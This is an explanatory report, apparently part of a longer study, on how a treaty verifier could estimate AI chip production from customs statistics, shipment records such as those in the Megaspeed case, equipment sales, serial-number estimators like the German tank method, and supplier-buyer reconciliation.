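A customs declaration gives a product code, a value, a weight or quantity, and the countries the goods come from and go to. Statistics offices add up these declarations every month. The first six digits of the product code come from the Harmonized System (HS), which nearly every country uses, and each country can add further digits of its own. AI hardware falls under different codes depending on how fully it has been assembled.

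| HS code | Official category | AI goods it can include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged AI chips | Phone and car processors |
| 8542.32 | Memories | HBM stacks | All other memory chips |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | GPU boards | Motherboards, memory modules |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Accelerator cards | Gaming graphics cards |
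| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers | Ordinary servers |

None of these codes isolates AI accelerators, because the HS classifies goods by type, not performance. The international codes change only about every five years, but a treaty could distinguish AI chips sooner by asking each party to add its own digits to the codes.

Shipment weight helps a little in distinguishing AI servers from ordinary ones. A 72-GPU Nvidia rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and sells for more than $3 million, which is over $2,000 per kilogram. An ordinary $10,000 server weighing 25 kilograms is worth $400 per kilogram. A rising value per kilogram therefore suggests that AI servers are replacing ordinary ones, though higher memory prices can also raise it.

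Every export should also appear as an import in the partner country's records. These paired figures, called mirror statistics, rarely match exactly, even when everyone reports honestly. Many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, and goods that leave in one month may arrive in the next. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last known destination. A Taiwanese server that stops in Singapore on its way to Germany could therefore appear in Taiwan's records as an export to Singapore and in Germany's as an import from Taiwan.

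### Taiwan's exports to the United States

Official data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) cover both sides of the trade between Taiwan and the United States. These are the totals for January to July 2025:

| HS code | Exports, according to Taiwan | Imports, according to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $19.1bn | $27.6bn |
| 8471.80 | $32.7bn | $8.8bn |
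| 8473.30 | $9.6bn | $23.0bn |
| Total | $61.5bn | $59.4bn |

The two countries' totals differ by less than 4 percent, but Taiwan recorded nearly four times as much as the United States under code 8471.80. The two customs services evidently classified many of the same goods under different codes. In July, Taiwan's exports of computer parts (8473.30) rose from $1.0 billion to $4.8 billion, while American imports under that code fell slightly. An analyst who followed only the Taiwanese figure could have mistaken the increase for a surge in production.

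The close match between the totals may also be partly coincidence. For all of 2024, Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion and the United States $47.6 billion, a difference of about 15 percent.

To estimate the number of chips from the 2025 import value, an analyst has to subtract the value of ordinary hardware and then divide by the value per chip. American imports from Taiwan under the three codes were $11.4 billion in the first seven months of 2023, when the AI boom was just beginning. If all of that was ordinary hardware and imports of it had not grown since, AI hardware made up $48.0 billion of the 2025 total. If ordinary imports had doubled, perhaps because companies were rushing to beat tariffs, AI hardware made up $36.6 billion.

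The value per chip could range from about $25,000, for a Hopper-generation GPU on a board, to $49,000, for one chip's share of a complete Blackwell rack. The trade data would then be consistent with any count from about 750,000 to 1.9 million chips. That range assumes all the chips were Nvidia's. If $2 billion of the hardware was instead Google's TPU v6e, at about $4,100 each, the count would rise by more than 400,000.

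This trade also covers only part of Taiwan's output. In July 2025 the United States imported $24.3 billion of goods under the three codes, of which $12.9 billion came from Taiwan. Much of the rest probably came from Mexico, where manufacturers put Taiwanese-made chips into servers. Adding up every country's imports would include these chips, but it would count a chip twice if it went to Mexico on a board and then to Texas in a server.

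News reports often hide these difficulties. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier. For April, TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relayed a TechNews story, which was based on an X post about Taiwanese government data. The headline was more specific than the data, because no customs code identifies Nvidia's GPUs.

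#### When one side has a reason to lie

Mirror statistics are most useful when a trader has to deceive one customs service but not the other. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler would have to hide the destination from Malaysia but would have less to fear in China, where selling these chips is legal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

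If the whole $3.2 billion difference was AI hardware worth $25,000 to $49,000 per chip, it amounted to 65,000 to 128,000 chips. Some of it could have an innocent explanation, such as Malaysian-made servers that Malaysia recorded as exports to Hong Kong. The comparison also can't detect goods that the trader falsely describes to customs in both countries, or goods that neither country records.

### Shipment records for sale

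Unlike monthly statistics, some countries' customs records of individual shipments name companies. Data firms collect these records and sell access to them. A record may include the date, buyer, seller, product code, quantity, value and a written description of the goods. The description is the most useful part because it can include the chip model.

Coverage depends on what each country releases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Southeast Asian trade data and other records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The United States releases the cargo lists of ships but not of aircraft, and expensive AI servers often fly. Taiwan and South Korea, where most AI chips and their memory come from, publish totals and not the records of named companies. (Other governments have restricted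 trade data that they used to release.)

The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half of one percent of the gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian statistics. The two figures cover different routes and years, but the contrast suggests that searching by chip model may miss many shipments. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, so it would have missed smuggled chips declared as "computer parts". It says that its findings almost certainly understate the real number.

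### Megaspeed's imports and its data centers

The best-known case in which journalists compared shipment records with an inspection involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used records from the data firm ImportGenius to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

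Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. According to Crypto News Navigator, the figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. Nvidia checked the data centers and counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a passage of Bloomberg's report quoted by Epoch AI. That left about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for.

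Late arrivals could explain some of the difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, in November 2025. If Nvidia took its inventory before these chips arrived, they would account for about a third of the missing GPUs, leaving about 32,500 unexplained. The declared value of the imported chips is about $45,000 each, close to outside estimates of the price per chip in a Blackwell rack, so the quantity in the records is probably a count of GPUs, not boards or racks.

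Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not say how many chips the warehouses held. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Stanciuc instead describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the count Nvidia gave American officials of chips sold through its hardware partners, which would be much less serious than missing chips.

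Megaspeed's chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, responded publicly on November 12, 2026. He said the company took its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously" and had hired a leading US law firm to conduct a full census of its GPUs and check its compliance, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The census could settle the question if the firm publishes it with serial numbers and locations.

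Investigators have not established that the chips went to China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and that Singapore has been investigating suspected false declarations about servers since February 2025. Later in November, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any took place.

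The size of Megaspeed's business is unclear. Pritchard (2026), in *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals*, relays a Reuters report that company records show deals worth almost three times the imports Bloomberg found. Deals can include orders that never arrived and hardware that was bought and resold, so the larger figure doesn't prove that customs records missed most of the chips. But a verifier would want to see both sets of records before treating 136,000 as a full count.

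An honest production declaration would have included all of Megaspeed's GPUs, wherever they went. The case matters to a verifier because outsiders could compare a chip count from shipment records with a physical inventory, and because a year later nobody has publicly explained the difference between the two.

### False descriptions and indirect routes

In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers being shipped between two Asian countries. The servers were declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If they had not been intercepted, they would have been recorded in trade statistics under the wrong code, or not at all, since many countries exclude goods in transit.

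Re-exports make it hard to tell where chips end up. Singapore began one investigation after an anonymous tip about servers from Dell and Supermicro. The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025) reports that the servers went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final stop. Accurate customs records from the three countries could show the same servers as an American export, a Singaporean import and re-export, and a Malaysian import.

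Free-trade zones create another gap in customs records. Companies can store or assemble goods there before formally importing them, and some countries leave the zones out of their main trade statistics. A verifier would need to know each country's practice before treating a mismatch as suspicious. Customs records also don't cover chips that stay in the country that made them, so a state with its own foundry, memory plant and data centers could make and use undeclared chips without exporting any of them.

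### What equipment sales can show

Such a state would still need chipmaking machines, and most of the advanced machines come from a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Analysts already use TSMC's tool orders to forecast its packaging capacity. Public equipment data cover many more factories, though in less detail.

SEMI, the industry's trade association, works with the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ) to collect sales figures from toolmakers. It publishes totals by region and by type of equipment, including wafer processing, packaging and testing. SEAJ also publishes monthly sales of Japanese-made equipment. The big toolmakers, such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, break down their revenue by region every quarter, and ASML reports how many lithography machines of each type it sold.

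Equipment spending alone is a poor guide to AI chip output. SEMI estimated 2024 equipment sales at about $117 billion worldwide, including roughly $50 billion to China and $17 billion to Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China spent about three times as much, largely because it was building factories for older kinds of chips.

The number of machines is more useful, because each can process only so many wafers:

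maximum wafers per month = machines × wafers exposed per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine exposes 160 wafers an hour for 500 hours a month, and each wafer needs 16 exposures. One machine could support 5,000 wafers a month. With the yield and packaging losses assumed earlier for the H100, those wafers would become about 240,000 chips a month, or 2.9 million a year.

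Lithography capacity gives only a very loose upper bound on a factory's output, because the factory also needs enough etching, deposition and inspection tools to keep up. The step with the least capacity gives the tightest bound. Still, if a state declared more lithography machines than its declared output required, inspectors could ask what the extra machines were used for.

The calculation also has to include every machine still in use, because factories run them for many years. Last quarter's sales show only how much the total has grown. New machines don't add output right away because engineers have to install and test them, which can take several quarters. A toolmaker may record the sale before or after that work is finished.

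#### Packaging and memory tools

A verifier would also want to count packaging and memory tools. SEMI's packaging category is a weak substitute because it includes machines that package cheap chips, and because some lithography and etching tools used on CoWoS lines may be counted under wafer processing instead.

HBM factories need machines that etch vertical connections through each memory die, and bonders that stack the dies. South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor, a leading maker of the bonders, discloses large orders to the country's stock exchange, often with the customer's name and the contract's value. The number of bonders gives another upper bound:

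maximum stacks per month = bonders × dies bonded per hour × working hours per month ÷ dies per stack

If a factory moves from stacks of eight dies to stacks of twelve, the same bonders can make a third fewer stacks. An analyst who missed the change would overestimate the maximum number of stacks by 50 percent.

#### Tools entering China

China publishes data on its imports of chipmaking machines under HS heading 8486. Its longer national codes separate some lithography machines from other tools, and dividing their total value by their number gives an average price that helps distinguish advanced models from basic ones. Analysts can check these figures against Dutch and Japanese export statistics. Packaging tools are harder to separate because the international code for assembly machines also covers equipment for making masks.

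Chinese companies have bought many tools early, in case new export controls block later purchases. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. Some of these tools may have gone into storage, so capacity could rise long after imports have fallen. An analyst who assumed a fixed delay between import and output would overestimate production at first and underestimate it later.

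Customs records don't cover machines that are both made and used in China. Naura and AMEC, two of the largest Chinese toolmakers, are publicly traded, so an analyst can add their revenue to the import figures, but a private or state-owned supplier may publish nothing. Secondhand machines can also change owners within the country without appearing in any trade data. A factory could therefore exceed an upper bound based on imports alone without importing any undeclared tools.

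## Estimating output from serial numbers

If a manufacturer numbers its products in order, anyone who sees a few of the numbers can estimate how many it has made. The method needs no prices, yields or customs codes. Allied economists used it during the Second World War to estimate how many tanks Germany was building, and German records later showed that most of their estimates were close. Whether it would work for AI chips depends mainly on how chipmakers number them.

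### How the Allies counted German tanks

According to Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), the work began in early 1943 at the American Embassy in London. Spies and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any output figure. Captured equipment was more useful, because German manufacturers marked it with serial numbers, dates and makers' names to trace faults and manage spare parts.

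The economists started with the markings from about 2,000 tires, each of which had a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year. Some of the codes were easy to break (Dunlop's months were the letters of "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards). Once they knew the dates, the economists could put each maker's serial numbers in order and calculate its monthly output. They estimated total production in early 1943 at 175,500 tires a month, and the actual average for that year was 186,100. Other intelligence estimates had ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million.

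For tanks, they collected about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured papers such as log books and repair records. Ruggles and Brodie compare the resulting estimates of monthly production with conventional intelligence and the records of the German armaments ministry:

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records | Error of serial-number estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
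| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | +39% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | −10% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | −4% |

The conventional estimates were between 4.5 and 8 times too high. They date from August 1942, and the economists started later with more captured material, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But conventional estimates were still too high by the time of the first tank report, when the accepted figure for all the tanks Germany had built was about 40,000 and the serial numbers implied no more than 14,000.

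### The formula

Suppose a factory has made N tanks, numbered 1 to N, and an analyst has seen a random sample of k serial numbers, the highest of which is m. The factory must have made at least m tanks, and probably more, since the newest tank is unlikely to be in the sample.

The k numbers divide the unseen ones into k + 1 gaps, with one below the lowest number, one between each pair of neighbors and one above the highest. In a random sample all the gaps have the same expected size, (N − k)/(k + 1). The highest number seen will therefore be, on average:

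average m = N − (N − k)/(k + 1) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1)

Putting the observed m in place of the average and solving for N gives:

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

In *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) reach the same result by calculating the probability of every possible m. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) gives a shorter argument. The unseen numbers below m fall into k gaps that average m/k − 1 in size, and the formula adds one such gap to m.

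If four tanks have the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the gaps before each number contain 18, 20, 1 and 17 unseen numbers, an average of 14. Adding that average to the highest number, 60, gives an estimate of 74 tanks. The formula gives the same result: 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74.

The true total cannot be below 60, but it could be well above 74. If the factory had made more than 125 tanks, the chance of four random serial numbers all being 60 or lower would be less than 5 percent. A cautious analyst would therefore report a range of 60 to 125.

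Larger samples narrow the range quickly. Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2018), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, give the variance of the estimate as (N − k)(N + 1)/(k(k + 2)). When the sample is a small part of total output, the typical error as a share of N is:

relative error ≈ 1/√(k(k + 2)) ≈ 1/k

The typical error is about 20 percent with four serial numbers, 9 percent with ten and 1 percent with a hundred. Doubling the sample roughly halves the error, whereas an ordinary survey would need four times as many responses to do the same. The total number of chips hardly affects the percentage error, so a hundred random serial numbers would be as informative about ten million chips as about 100,000.

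### Broken sequences and biased samples

The formula assumes that the manufacturer used every number in the sequence, that the analyst knows where the sequence started, and that every product was equally likely to be in the sample.

An unknown starting point is the easiest problem to fix. The analyst uses the difference between the highest and lowest numbers seen, s, in place of m:

N ≈ s(k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1

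For the four tanks, s is 41 and the estimate falls to 67. Clark and colleagues had not found this version in print, but Cheng and colleagues credit it to Goodman, the statistician who published the original formula in 1952. If the first serial number is unknown, the typical error with four numbers rises from about 20 percent to 33 percent. In large samples, the error is about 1.4 times what it would be if the first number were known.

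Unused serial numbers can cause far larger errors. If one factory numbers its chips from 1 to 100,000 and another from 500,001 to 600,000, an analyst who treats the two ranges as one sequence will estimate about 600,000 chips, three times the true total.

The serial numbers on German tank chassis had gaps. Each type of tank had its own series, and a central authority gave each assembler one or more bands of numbers within it. Two models never shared a block of a hundred, so the rest of a block went unused whenever the design changed. The economists studying the numbers noticed that low endings were more common than high ones. For the Mark I tank, 37 percent of the sampled numbers ended in 00 to 25 and only 18 percent in 76 to 100. If assemblers always filled the first quarter of each block, those frequencies imply that they used about 68 percent of the numbers. An analyst who assumed full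 blocks would have overestimated output by nearly half.

Another obstacle was that three-letter codes replaced the assemblers' names after 1940. However, most firms kept using the same distinctive nameplates. Krupp's Magdeburg plant, for example, filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code in its place. The army inspectors at each plant also kept stamping the same personal numbers on the tanks they approved.

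Parts were sometimes easier to count than tanks. Gearboxes had one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so one or two new tanks could be enough to update an estimate. Before D-Day, the Allies had only two Panther tanks to examine, but each had 48 rubber-tired wheels marked with the number of the mold that made the tire. The highest number from one tire company was 77 and the average gap was about 3, so the economists credited it with about 80 molds. British manufacturers told them how many tires a mold could produce. They concluded that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, and the true figure was 276. (Some of that accuracy must have been luck, since they had to assume that the molds ran at full capacity and guess how many wheels went to repairs.)

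The worst errors came from gaps in the sample. Field teams were so interested in Panthers that they neglected assault guns, and the economists underestimated assault-gun production by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943. Their first report on the V-2 rocket gave a minimum of 670 when Germany had built 1,900, because the test rockets had a separate number series and never landed in England or Belgium. Later V-2 estimates were at most 17 percent off.

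The economists counted parts of the V-1 flying bomb and inferred that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The real number was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly. An analyst who counted AI chips from the numbers on their processor dies could also overestimate output when packaging is scarce.

### Numbers on AI chips

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have serial numbers. In a guide for customers, NVIDIA (2023) says that the number is printed visibly on every GPU and that software can also read it. The documentation for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring program, describes the number as globally unique and unchangeable, but adds that several GPUs on one board may share it. An analyst could therefore count boards instead of GPUs.

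NVIDIA has published the serial number format for at least one of its other products, the Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and similar devices. The format has three digits for the manufacturer, two for the week, two for the year, and a six-digit number that rises by one with each unit built that week (NVIDIA, 2021).

The data-center serial numbers in the 2023 guide also have 13 digits. If they encode dates in the same way, the number shown for an H100 corresponds to the 26th week of 2022, which is plausible. Another corresponds to spring 2019, but the guide lists that GPU's production date as April 2021. Nvidia may use a different format for these products, or some of the examples may be invented.

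If the format is the same, two of the guide's examples come from one manufacturer in the second week of 2020, with the counter at 11,008 and 12,233. The formula would then give an estimate of about 18,300 boards built by that manufacturer that week. This only illustrates the method, because both numbers are supposed to come from the same computer and so are a poor random sample. The counter might also cover every Nvidia product the manufacturer built, including many that aren't AI chips.

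A counter that restarts every week creates a separate block of serial numbers for each manufacturer and week. Other hardware makers use similar systems. Intel restarted the count each week for its small Edison boards, and MiTAC's *HOWTO CHECK PRODUCTION DATE VIA SERIAL NUMBER* describes server serial numbers that combine the year and week with a four-digit production number.

Weekly blocks of serial numbers have known starting points and dates, but they require many more samples than a continuous series to estimate output equally well. Suppose an analyst has four random serial numbers from each week of a year, 208 in all, and output is steady. Each weekly estimate has a typical error of 20 percent, but these errors partly cancel, so the estimate for the year has an error of about 3 percent. With 208 random numbers from one continuous series, the error would be about half a percent.

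Markings on the chip package are less helpful. NVIDIA's *N18E-G3, N18E-G2, & N18E-G1 GPUs New Product Notice*, which covers laptop GPUs, lists codes for the packaging company, country, week of assembly and production lot. An analyst could use these codes to sort a sample by factory and date, but the lot number identifies only a batch, so it doesn't show a chip's place in a sequence.

### Where a sample could come from

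Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI chip output based on serial numbers. The method has worked at least roughly for consumer electronics. One serial-number estimate put production of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, at 12.5 million units, which matches the low end of other estimates. Anyone who tried it on Nvidia's chips could test the result against the company's statement, cited by Epoch AI, that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025.

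Resale listings sometimes include photographs of labels, and repair firms and teardown laboratories handle the chips themselves. People also post the output of nvidia-smi online when they ask for technical help. A contributor to *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, looked through many such posts and found that the output never included a serial number for GeForce gaming cards. That would at least keep most gaming cards out of a sample drawn from these posts.

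None of these sources provides a random sample. Used and broken chips are older than average, so the highest serial number in the sample will lag behind production. If the newest fifth of a company's chips is not yet visible to outsiders, the estimate will be about 20 percent too low, however many numbers the analyst collects. Google kept its TPUs in-house for years, so there are even fewer of them to sample.

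The estimate depends heavily on the highest serial number, so one counterfeit label with a very high number could make an honest manufacturer appear to have underreported its output. In *GPU authenticity*, another forum thread, a buyer wondered whether two H100s were counterfeit or refurbished, and a reply recommended a cryptographic check that the chip is genuine. A verifier should insist on this check for the chips with the highest numbers in a sample, but would also have to confirm that each label belongs to its chip.

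Inspections would provide much better samples. In the 1980s, Israel let some Americans see the production line of its Merkava tank while keeping the production figures secret, but the tanks had serial numbers. The register of chip clusters in MIRI's draft treaty could give a verifier millions of serial numbers.

With a continuous series, the verifier could detect undeclared production without finding the hidden chips. The factory in the discussion of teardowns declares a million chips and makes 1.1 million. If it sends 100,000 to a secret data center but numbers everything in order, the chips it sells openly will have numbers up to about 1,100,000. If it took the hidden chips evenly from the whole series, one in eleven of the others would have a number above a million, and a random sample of 32 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The factory might say that it had skipped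 some numbers or scrapped some chips, so the verifier would also need a record of every unused number.

### Identifiers that hide or preserve the count

A manufacturer can prevent this kind of estimate by assigning serial numbers at random from a very large range. The highest number in a sample then depends on the size of the range, not on how many chips exist. A 64-bit serial number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and the formula would give an estimate of roughly that size whether the factory had made a thousand chips or ten million.

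Scrambling a sequential number also hides its place in the sequence from anyone who cannot reverse the scrambling. Nvidia's *System ECID Information* describes a factory-set identifier on its automotive chips that software can read in hashed form, scrambled by a mathematical function. Two chips made one after the other would have hashes with no visible connection. Nvidia's GPUs have two identifiers besides the serial number, one of them a 64-bit value, but the nvidia-smi documentation guarantees only that they are unique, not that they are sequential.

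Unique identifiers still allow a weaker method, capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. The analyst takes two independent samples and sees how many chips appear in both:

N ≈ first sample × second sample ÷ number in both

If a million chips exist, two random samples of 10,000 would share about 100, and a capture-recapture estimate based on them would have a typical error of about 10 percent. If serial numbers are sequential, a random sample of 100 would give an error of 1 percent. Capture-recapture also misses chips that neither sample could have included, such as those in a secret data center.

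An agreement could require every AI chip of a given model to get the next number in a single series when it passes its final test. The manufacturer would record each number it skipped or scrapped. Companies would object to printing the number openly, because rivals could then work out their sales, but they could print an encrypted version and give the key only to the treaty's technical body. The chip could also store the number permanently and sign it cryptographically, so swapping labels would not change it.

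A determined cheat would leave its hidden chips out of the series, as happened with the German test rockets. The agreement could ban possession of unnumbered chips, so that finding one would be enough to prove a violation. The factory might respond by reusing numbers from its other chips on its 100,000 hidden ones. Even if the hidden chips were as easy to sample as the rest, a random sample of 1,000 chips would have only an 8 percent chance of including two with the same number, compared with 87 percent for a sample of 5,000.

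## Reconciling the accounts of buyers and suppliers

Every sale should appear in the accounts of two companies, the seller and the buyer. Other companies also have records of the memory in an AI chip, its packaging and the server it goes into. A verifier can compare all these records with each other and with the chipmaker's declaration, and look for chips or components that appear in one set of accounts but not in another.

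### The balance at each step

Over any period, a manufacturer's accounts for a product must satisfy:

opening stock + production = shipments + closing stock + losses

Suppose a factory starts a quarter with 50,000 finished chips, makes a million, ships 930,000 and scraps 20,000. It should have 100,000 left. If inspectors count only 60,000, then 40,000 chips are missing.

The same equation applies at every step of the supply chain. For a company that buys and uses a component, deliveries replace production and the amount used replaces shipments.

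| Step | What comes in | What goes out | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Finished wafers | Working dies | Faulty dies |
| Memory | Memory dies | HBM stacks | Faulty stacks |
| Packaging | Logic dies and HBM stacks | Packaged chips | Failed packages |
| Servers | Packaged chips | Servers | Faulty boards |
| Data centers | Servers | Retired servers | Broken chips |

A factory that makes 1.1 million chips but declares a million can easily balance its own accounts by leaving 100,000 chips out of both production and shipments. It has less control over the memory makers' accounts. At eight HBM stacks per chip, those firms would have delivered 8.8 million stacks, but the declared chips would contain only 8 million. If the factory reported the other 800,000 stacks as lost in packaging, it would be claiming that 9 percent of its packages had failed. Epoch AI assumes failure rates of 1 to 5 percent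 for TSMC's mature type of CoWoS packaging. If the factory said the stacks were in storage, an inspector could ask to see them.

### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI has built a public model that does much of this reconciliation for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It takes the number of chips each company sold, mostly estimated from revenue, and calculates what went into them:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

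CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because failed packages also use up components.

The model then shifts this consumption back about ten weeks for logic and eight weeks for packaging and memory. For packaging and memory, it assigns two-thirds to the quarter before the sale and one-third to the quarter of the sale. Finally, it adds chips the companies made but did not sell, and divides the total by the estimated supply of each component.

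Epoch AI first reported that the four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. Its more detailed version gives 87 percent for CoWoS, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic. The two logic figures imply similar numbers of wafers, roughly 400,000 and 380,000. They differ mainly because the earlier version assumed that TSMC finished logic wafers 16 weeks before the sale, so it compared the chips with an earlier period, when supply was smaller. (Epoch AI gives yet another delay, 12 weeks, in its FAQ.)

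These shares suggest that hidden production would be easiest to notice in packaging and HBM. If the four designers had secretly made 10 percent more chips in 2025, they would have needed another 9 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 1 percent of its advanced logic wafers. The unused tenth of CoWoS capacity was enough to package at most 11 percent more chips, while the logic wafers that went to other products were enough for seven times as many chips as the four designers made.

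Logic wafers should soon become a better check. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank IFP, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will use about 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. At 86 percent, using all the remaining wafers for AI would increase TSMC's output of 3 nm AI chips by at most 16 percent.

The scarcest component can also change within a year. Packaging capacity was almost fully used in early 2025, but by the fourth quarter the four designers were using 97 percent of HBM, which left enough for only 3 percent more chips. Epoch AI warns that the fourth-quarter HBM estimate is sensitive to its assumptions about inventory.

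### A packaging balance for 2025

The supply of 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers in Epoch AI's first version covers packaging between early November 2024 and early November 2025. A 90 percent share of the midpoint, 602,500 wafers, is about 542,000, which leaves about 60,000 for everyone else.

The detailed model covers packaging in the calendar year 2025:

| | CoWoS wafers | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|
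| Nvidia | 377,000 | 58.5% |
| Google | 81,000 | 12.6% |
| AMD | 55,000 | 8.5% |
| Amazon | 47,000 | 7.3% |
| Residual | 84,000 | 13% |
| Total supply | 644,000 | 100% |

The total follows from Nvidia's wafer count and its share of the total, and the figures for Amazon and the residual follow from the four designers' combined share of 87 percent. Shifting the year about two months later raises supply by roughly 40,000 wafers and the residual by 24,000.

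The residual is everything the model does not assign to the four designers. It would include any hidden chips, but also chips designed by Meta, Microsoft and others, unused packaging capacity at TSMC, and errors elsewhere in the table. At 15 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, 84,000 wafers would produce about 1.2 million chips.

Small changes in the assumptions about Nvidia have a large effect on the residual. The table below is based on the illustrative assumption that the count of 377,000 wafers was calculated from 15 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield.

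| Packages per wafer | Packaging yield | Nvidia's wafers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 353,000 | 108,000 |
| 15 | 95% | 377,000 | 84,000 |
| 14 | 95% | 404,000 | 57,000 |
| 15 | 90% | 398,000 | 63,000 |
| 14 | 90% | 426,000 | 35,000 |

The four designers' consumption is almost seven times the residual, so an error of 1 percent in their total changes the residual by nearly 7 percent. Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by adding the areas of the dies and memory stacks, then calculating how many interposers fit on a wafer. A teardown laboratory could remove most of the error in this estimate by measuring the interposer directly, but it could not measure the yield because failed packages never leave the factory.

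Work done outside TSMC can also distort the balance. IFP's industry sources said that Amkor was packaging most new H200s for China in early 2026. If Amkor packaged all 250,000 H200s reportedly made by early March, at 25 per wafer, assigning them to TSMC would overstate the use of TSMC's capacity by 10,000 wafers.

Analysts can check a capacity forecast against a buyer's bookings. IFP reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. If TSMC's capacity grew to only 100,000 wafers per month by the end of the year, as Epoch AI assumes in its range, about 170,000 to 220,000 wafers would be left for everyone else. Google, AMD and Amazon already used 183,000 in 2025, and demand for their chips has grown. The newer forecast of 130,000 per month would leave 350,000 to 400,000, which is much more plausible.

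#### A residual that matched real purchases

In the fourth quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's model couldn't assign about 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory at the time, and Samsung reportedly sent them 7 million stacks that December. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or roughly half to two-thirds of the unassigned HBM. In the next quarter, with new American export controls in force, the unassigned share fell to 15 percent.

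This is encouraging, but an analyst might not have spotted the stockpiling without already knowing about it. The four designers used 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was at least 32 percent in every quarter. The fourth quarter stands out much more in dollars, with an increase of roughly $1 billion over the third, but the whole market grew by half in those three months.

### Chips in inventory

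Companies report inventory at what it cost them to make or buy. An outsider can therefore write the balance in dollars:

cost of goods made or bought ≈ cost of goods sold + growth in inventory

Nvidia reported a cost of revenue of $24.1 billion for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, and reported that its inventory grew from $25.8 billion in late April to $31.6 billion at the end of the quarter. It therefore made or bought about $29.9 billion of goods during the quarter, and an estimate based only on sales would have missed almost a fifth of them. Not all of the inventory increase was AI chips, because inventory also includes raw materials and gaming products.

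Unfinished goods made up $13.4 billion of the July inventory, up $4.6 billion since January. Some of this was probably for the new Rubin generation, which brought in $20 billion in the following quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75 percent, those systems would have cost about $5 billion to make.

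#### From dollars to chips

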